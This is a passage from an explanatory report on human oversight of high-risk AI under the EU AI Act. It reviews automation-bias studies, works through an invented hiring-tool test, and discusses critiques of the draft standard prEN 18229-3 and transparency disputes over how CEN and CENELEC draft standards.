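Longer training did not prevent automation bias in doctors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training each diagnosed six written cases. Half could consult error-free advice from ChatGPT, and the other half could consult advice with deliberate errors in three cases. Average scores were 84.9% with the error-free advice and 73.3% with the flawed advice, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the effect on those who did may be larger.

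The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show how much the training helped. It also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with none, so some of the 14 points may reflect the loss of useful help instead of automation bias.

Experience offers some protection against automation bias. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. This supports Article 26(2)'s emphasis on competence, though even the very experienced readers got more than half of these cases wrong.

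Design changes look more promising, and they are also the easiest for a product standard to require. Wang and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the system had hidden its diagnosis on the 16 scans where it was most likely to mislead. Cases of clinicians being misled would have fallen by 41.7%, and helpful corrections by only 3.2%. Total errors would have fallen less, from 290 to 265. The team ran this simulation on the same data it had used to choose the scans, so a new trial might find a smaller benefit. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions can improve human-artificial intelligence collaboration* (Brown, Wrenn and colleagues, 2026) explored a similar approach, in which the system withholds predictions that are likely to be poor.

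The form of an explanation also matters. *LLM reasoning format shapes radiology accuracy* reports on a 2026 study by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues in which radiologists were most accurate when a language model explained its diagnosis step by step, with accuracy 12.2% higher than without AI. A list of possible diagnoses, a familiar format in medicine, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A provider that chose the list format for clause 5.6.1 could therefore make clause 5.5 harder to meet.

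*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine gave paid online workers tasks in which they had no stake or knowledge. Where experts did tasks from their own jobs, the evidence of bias was much weaker or absent. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias appears to vary by task, interface and accountability. A provider should therefore test its own product with people who do the job, since a figure from another field could be far too high or too low.

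### A worked test

Suppose a provider tests a hiring tool on 100 applications for which a panel of experienced recruiters has agreed on the right decision. The tool is wrong in 20 of them. One group of reviewers judges the applications alone, and a comparable group sees the tool's output first. The invented results, averaged over each group, are:

| | Correct when the AI is right (80 cases) | Correct when the AI is wrong (20 cases) | Total correct |
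|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers alone | 68 | 16 | 84 |
| Reviewers shown the output | 78 | 10 | 88 |

The drop from 16 correct decisions to 10 measures automation bias. Seeing the output led reviewers to make a net six more errors in the 20 cases. The four cases that they get wrong alone are not part of the bias, because those errors occur without the AI. A net six could also mean that the output misled reviewers in eight cases and helped them in two by prompting them to think harder.

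Total accuracy rises from 84 to 88, so a provider could truthfully advertise that its tool makes recruiters more accurate, even though they now catch only half of its errors. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) shows why it is worth separating cases where the AI is right from cases where it is wrong. On 122 difficult items, one form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points where the AI was right, but brought no significant gain where it was wrong.

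The provider also needs the 80 other cases, because a reviewer who rejects every recommendation would catch all 20 errors but also reject 80 correct recommendations. Reviewers' judgment can also shift in subtler ways. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that AI recommendations changed how much evidence people wanted before they said yes, even when their overall performance stayed the same. Experts shifted as much as novices.

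Asking reviewers whether they are aware of automation bias would not reveal the drop. They could all define the term, sign a form confirming their training and still get the six cases wrong. Wang and colleagues' interviews suggest that people do not notice automation bias when it happens to them. Detecting the drop requires comparing decisions made with and without the output.

The comparison needs enough reviewers. With only one in each group, chance alone would produce a gap of six or more about one time in ten, by Fisher's exact test. If a standard specified the number of reviewers, the mix of cases and the calculation, different laboratories could get similar results, which is roughly what the Commission's checklist requires. The standard would still have to set the largest acceptable drop.

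In this test the AI is wrong in one case out of five. A good product might be wrong in one out of a hundred, so each reviewer would need about 2,000 ordinary cases to see 20 errors. At three minutes per case, that is 100 hours. The provider therefore has to plant errors or select past cases in which the system failed. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) used 20 brain scans, half of which contained at least one false alarm from the AI.

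Reviewers who meet a planted error in every fifth case soon become suspicious, so the test may understate how much they would trust the system in normal work. Dratsch and colleagues made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust. A provider could also plant fewer errors and recruit more reviewers. If a deployer repeats the test during normal work, it should use fictitious applicants, because otherwise a reviewer who misses a planted error would send a real person a rejection.

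## What do academics and civil society object to, and what are the replies?

Most of the published criticism predates prEN 18229-3 and concerns either Article 14 or AI standardisation in general. The groups best placed to criticise the draft itself include ETUC, the consumer organisation ANEC, the equality bodies' network Equinet and the digital rights network EDRi, but none of them seems to have published comments from the summer's enquiry. The draft may already address some of the older objections in passages that only its buyers can read.

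### What counts as effective oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight but does not define "effective". Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, propose a definition based on what they take to be the main purpose of oversight, reducing risk. In their view, a person can do this reliably only if she meets four conditions. Judging by the titles, several clauses of the draft bear on them:

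| Condition | What it means | Relevant clauses |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change what the system does or what follows from it | 5.7 (disregard, override, reverse, safe state), 5.2.2 (reaction time) |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough to see when to act and how | 5.6 (interpretation, training material) |
| Self-control | She can decide on an action and carry it through, which requires attention | 5.2.5 (overload), 5.5 (automation bias) |
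| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk | Possibly 5.2.5 (conflict) |

The draft seems to offer least on intentions, which depend largely on the employer. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an HR manager who must both invite the best candidates and guard against unfairness. These duties conflict if the only way to remedy unfairness is to invite people who look less suitable. They also point out that people who must report every override may let a wrong output stand if they expect trouble explaining the override. A provider that adds a compulsory form to the override button could therefore weaken oversight even though its records improve.

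Sterz and colleagues call Article 14(4) a "loose collection of items". Some items are concrete, such as a stop button, and others are vague, such as understanding the system's limitations. The article does not mention the system's input, although a recruiter may need to see that the software misread a CV. They fear that standards bodies with so little guidance will write standards that fail in court, and they see the EU's reliance on standards as a potential threat to the oversight requirement. Because a standard creates only a presumption of conformity, a court would still have to decide whether oversight in a disputed case was effective.

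Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, argue that a person can be part of a process without overseeing it. They distinguish between a gate and a switch. If no rejection email goes out until a recruiter releases it, she is a gate. If the emails go out by default and she can stop them, she is a switch. They see the oversight required by the AI Act as a form of the switch role in which the person is also prepared and able to intervene effectively. A recruiter who releases 400 rejections in ten minutes is still a gate, but she is hardly overseeing the system. One person can have both roles, which Baum and Laux treat as a problem for designers to solve.

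Their distinctions could help with two ambiguities in the draft. "Retrospective review" might take place before or after an output takes effect. Baum and Laux treat this difference as more important than how much time has passed, because a person can change a particular decision only before it takes effect. They also describe an "anticipatory" form of control, in which people set limits beforehand, such as adjusting the sensitivity of a car that brakes in an emergency faster than anyone could react. The automatic limits in the earlier grid example would qualify if people could inspect the system's behaviour and revise the limits. Limits that nobody can revise are part of the design. Even revisable limits would count as oversight in the legal sense only if they passed the test of effective intervention.

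These critics are not independent of one another, so their agreement counts for less than agreement between separate groups would. Baum co-wrote both papers and the comparison between checklists and experiments, and Laux co-wrote the analysis of automation bias in the AI Act.

A defender of the draft could reply that a standard can be useful without defining effectiveness, because what works depends on the case. Sterz and colleagues concede that their own definition is also abstract and vague. A rule requiring every later step to use the recruiter's corrected list would prevent one kind of failure, however a court interprets the word "effective".

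This reply is good for controls and information, which an auditor can test in the product. It is less convincing for attention and intentions, which vary with the workplace. As Sterz and colleagues argue, the courts will make the final decision, but few cases are likely to reach them. Until a court rules, an authority that doubts a product needs evidence that people fail to catch its errors. Clause 5.5.2 could help produce that evidence if it requires an experiment.

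### Fundamental rights in a product standard

European product standards have traditionally dealt with matters such as health and safety. The AI Act adds fundamental rights, which Ho-Dac (2023), in *Considering Fundamental Rights in the European Standardisation of Artificial Intelligence*, calls unprecedented in this family of EU product laws. The European Commission (2025) acknowledged in a letter that this "might appear as a new challenge" for harmonised standards. Deciding how large a risk of unfair rejection is tolerable is much harder than measuring how hard a machine door closes on a hand, and the answer may differ between hiring, credit and border control.

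Ho-Dac and Martinez (2024), in *Contrôle humain de l'Intelligence Artificielle et normalisation technique*, ask which questions about human oversight belong in the law and which in a standard. The EU's Court of Justice holds that only the legislature may set the essential rules on a subject, which are those that require political choices. Legal scholars count rules on fundamental rights as essential. Unlike standards, laws come from elected institutions, bind everyone and are free to read. The Court's case law concerns the boundary between legislation and other official acts, so Ho-Dac and Martinez apply it to standards only by analogy.

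A technical setting can involve a political choice. In an invented example, a hiring tool would wrongly reject 40 of 1,000 applicants, but it can alert a recruiter to borderline cases. A narrow setting produces 50 alerts and catches 10 of the wrong rejections, while a wide one produces 300 alerts and catches 30. At three minutes per alert, the recruiter needs 2.5 hours with the narrow setting and 15 hours with the wide one. The provider is therefore weighing 12.5 hours of work against 20 people's chance of an interview. A standard could require the provider to measure and disclose these figures. If it also prescribed the setting, the committee would be deciding how much recruiter time employers should spend to prevent wrong rejections.

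Ho-Dac reports that some people consider fundamental rights a matter for the EU's political institutions, while others want engineers to take them into account from the start. She sides with the second group, because the risks of high-risk AI include violations of rights and a standard that ignored them would fail at part of its purpose. She adds that the drafters would need expertise in fundamental rights. Ho-Dac is a volunteer expert on the French standards body's AI commission, so she has first-hand knowledge of the process and some stake in it.

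The main argument for common technical requirements is that leaving human oversight undefined may be worse. Ho-Dac and Martinez note that when a law requires oversight without saying what it involves, as earlier EU laws did, companies have to work it out alone, or a judge does so after a dispute. A company that sells hiring software in several countries would then have to guess what each authority expects. A standard gives it more certainty and gives auditors a minimum to check, such as whether the system can withdraw a decision after it has taken effect. That minimum can be the same for a bank and a school even if the consequences of an error differ.

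The objection is therefore stronger against some clauses than others. The legislature made the political choices about the two-person check for biometric identification, including its exceptions, and the standard only has to make the check work. Clause 5.4.2, on the limits of residual risk, stays within the usual role of a standard if it requires providers to justify the risk they leave to deployers. But if it says how much risk to people's rights is acceptable, the drafters are making policy. The Commission has also stopped asking for oversight measures specific to particular kinds of system, so the draft may leave the hardest questions to providers.

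*For a standardisation governance act* (2024), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, calls on lawmakers to write product laws detailed enough to leave standards bodies little discretion. It also calls for a check that each proposal does not delegate lawmaking. This would be good practice for future laws, but it comes too late for Article 14.

### Public rules from a private committee

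Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that investigates corporate lobbying, objects to how CEN and CENELEC write AI standards in general. In July 2025 it complained to the European Ombudsman that the Commission was failing to make the process transparent, open and accountable. It wants the experts' affiliations, the minutes and the working documents to be public, and consultants to disclose their clients. It also says a few large companies dominate the work. A policy paper from the Weizenbaum Institute in Germany similarly argues that large corporations can dominate because the consultation of other groups is not binding.

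The complaint relies on two rulings of the Court of Justice, neither of which was about access to minutes or drafts. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the court held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though a private body writes it, citing the Commission's detailed monitoring of that work. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two organisations sought free access to toy safety standards that the Commission had refused to release. The court ruled that an overriding public interest required disclosure, because people must be able to read the law.

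In January 2025 the European Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory, referring to the standards bodies, that it was "not responsible for the content they produce" or for how they produce it. The European Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, found this difficult to reconcile with the case law. On 26 September 2025 she opened an inquiry with 13 questions, published in the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She also observed that the drafters would have to make broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones.

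In its reply of February 2026, the European Commission accepted responsibility for monitoring the work and assessing finished standards, but not for their technical content. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as observers, who have no vote and do no drafting. When the Commission reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, it found problems with their level of detail, their structure and scope, and how they fitted together. After the Commission cites a standard, a member state or the European Parliament can still object formally, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

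These powers over the result are substantial, but they do not help an outsider find out why the committee chose one wording over another. CEN and CENELEC keep working documents within the organisations that take part, and participants may not reveal who attended or whom the attendees work for without consent. When Corporate Europe Observatory asked the Commission for experts' affiliations and one working group's agendas and minutes, the Commission answered that it did not hold them. But it told the Ombudswoman that some of its officials can log in to the platform where CEN and CENELEC keep the committee's documents. The only affiliation the platform shows is the national body that appointed each expert.

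The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the 2024 ruling does not cover drafts and minutes. It also argues that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. The first point is a fair reading of the ruling, but it does not settle whether the public has another claim to see them. The Commission publishes proposals for EU laws while Parliament and the Council are still debating them, although those proposals have no legal effect either. According to the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, Anjinho noted in April 2026 that the court had not decided the question. She asked for a meeting about what legal means the Commission has to require more openness.

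### Who takes part, and how fast they work

The Commission responded to the claim that industry dominates by citing the committee's own survey from spring 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts together made up more than half of the respondents. But only 146 of the 195 eligible people answered, so that majority could be as few as 74 people, or 38% of those eligible. If everyone who didn't answer worked for industry, industry could have a clear majority. But civil society experts may have been too busy to reply, in which case the survey could understate their share.

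Another weakness is that the category of independent experts could include consultants with industry clients. A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, because a company can pay an engineer to attend every meeting and write text, while a charity's expert may have to cover several committees. The Commission itself mentions the length of the process and the cost of taking part as obstacles.

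Civil society does have a role, however. According to the European Commission, ANEC has experts in all the working groups, ETUC leads the task group on inclusiveness, and Equinet and the children's rights group 5Rights also take part. An association for small businesses leads Working Group 2. EU grants for standardisation work average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for ETUC, though these sums cover every subject from toys to AI. The Commission also defends a central role for industry because companies have technical knowledge and will have to apply the standards.

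In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC introduced measures that let standards skip the second vote and allowed small groups to draft the texts. Members of the committee objected that this undermines consensus. Their concern is reasonable, because a small group can settle the wording before most members see it, and without the second vote, national bodies lose their last chance to reject a text if its drafters ignored their comments.

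Despite the measures, national bodies can still vote a draft down at enquiry, as they did with the quality management draft. If prEN 18229-3 passes its enquiry narrowly, the committee could show that it takes consensus seriously by resolving the main comments before publication instead of leaving them for the next edition.

Anjinho closed her inquiry on 25 November 2026 without finding maladministration. According to the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that it reviews the substance of standards before approving them. She still encouraged the Commission to press for more transparent procedures and made several non-binding suggestions. Her decision weakens the claim that nobody supervises the private drafters, but supports the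 demand for more transparency.

The Commission plans to replace the standardisation regulation to speed up the work and better represent smaller companies, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). Smaller companies could balance the large technology firms, but including them would not by itself make any minutes public. For prEN 18229-3, the most useful change now would be to publish the enquiry comments with the committee's answers. Outsiders could then see, for example, whether anyone had asked for a pass mark in the automation bias test, and why the drafters agreed or refused.
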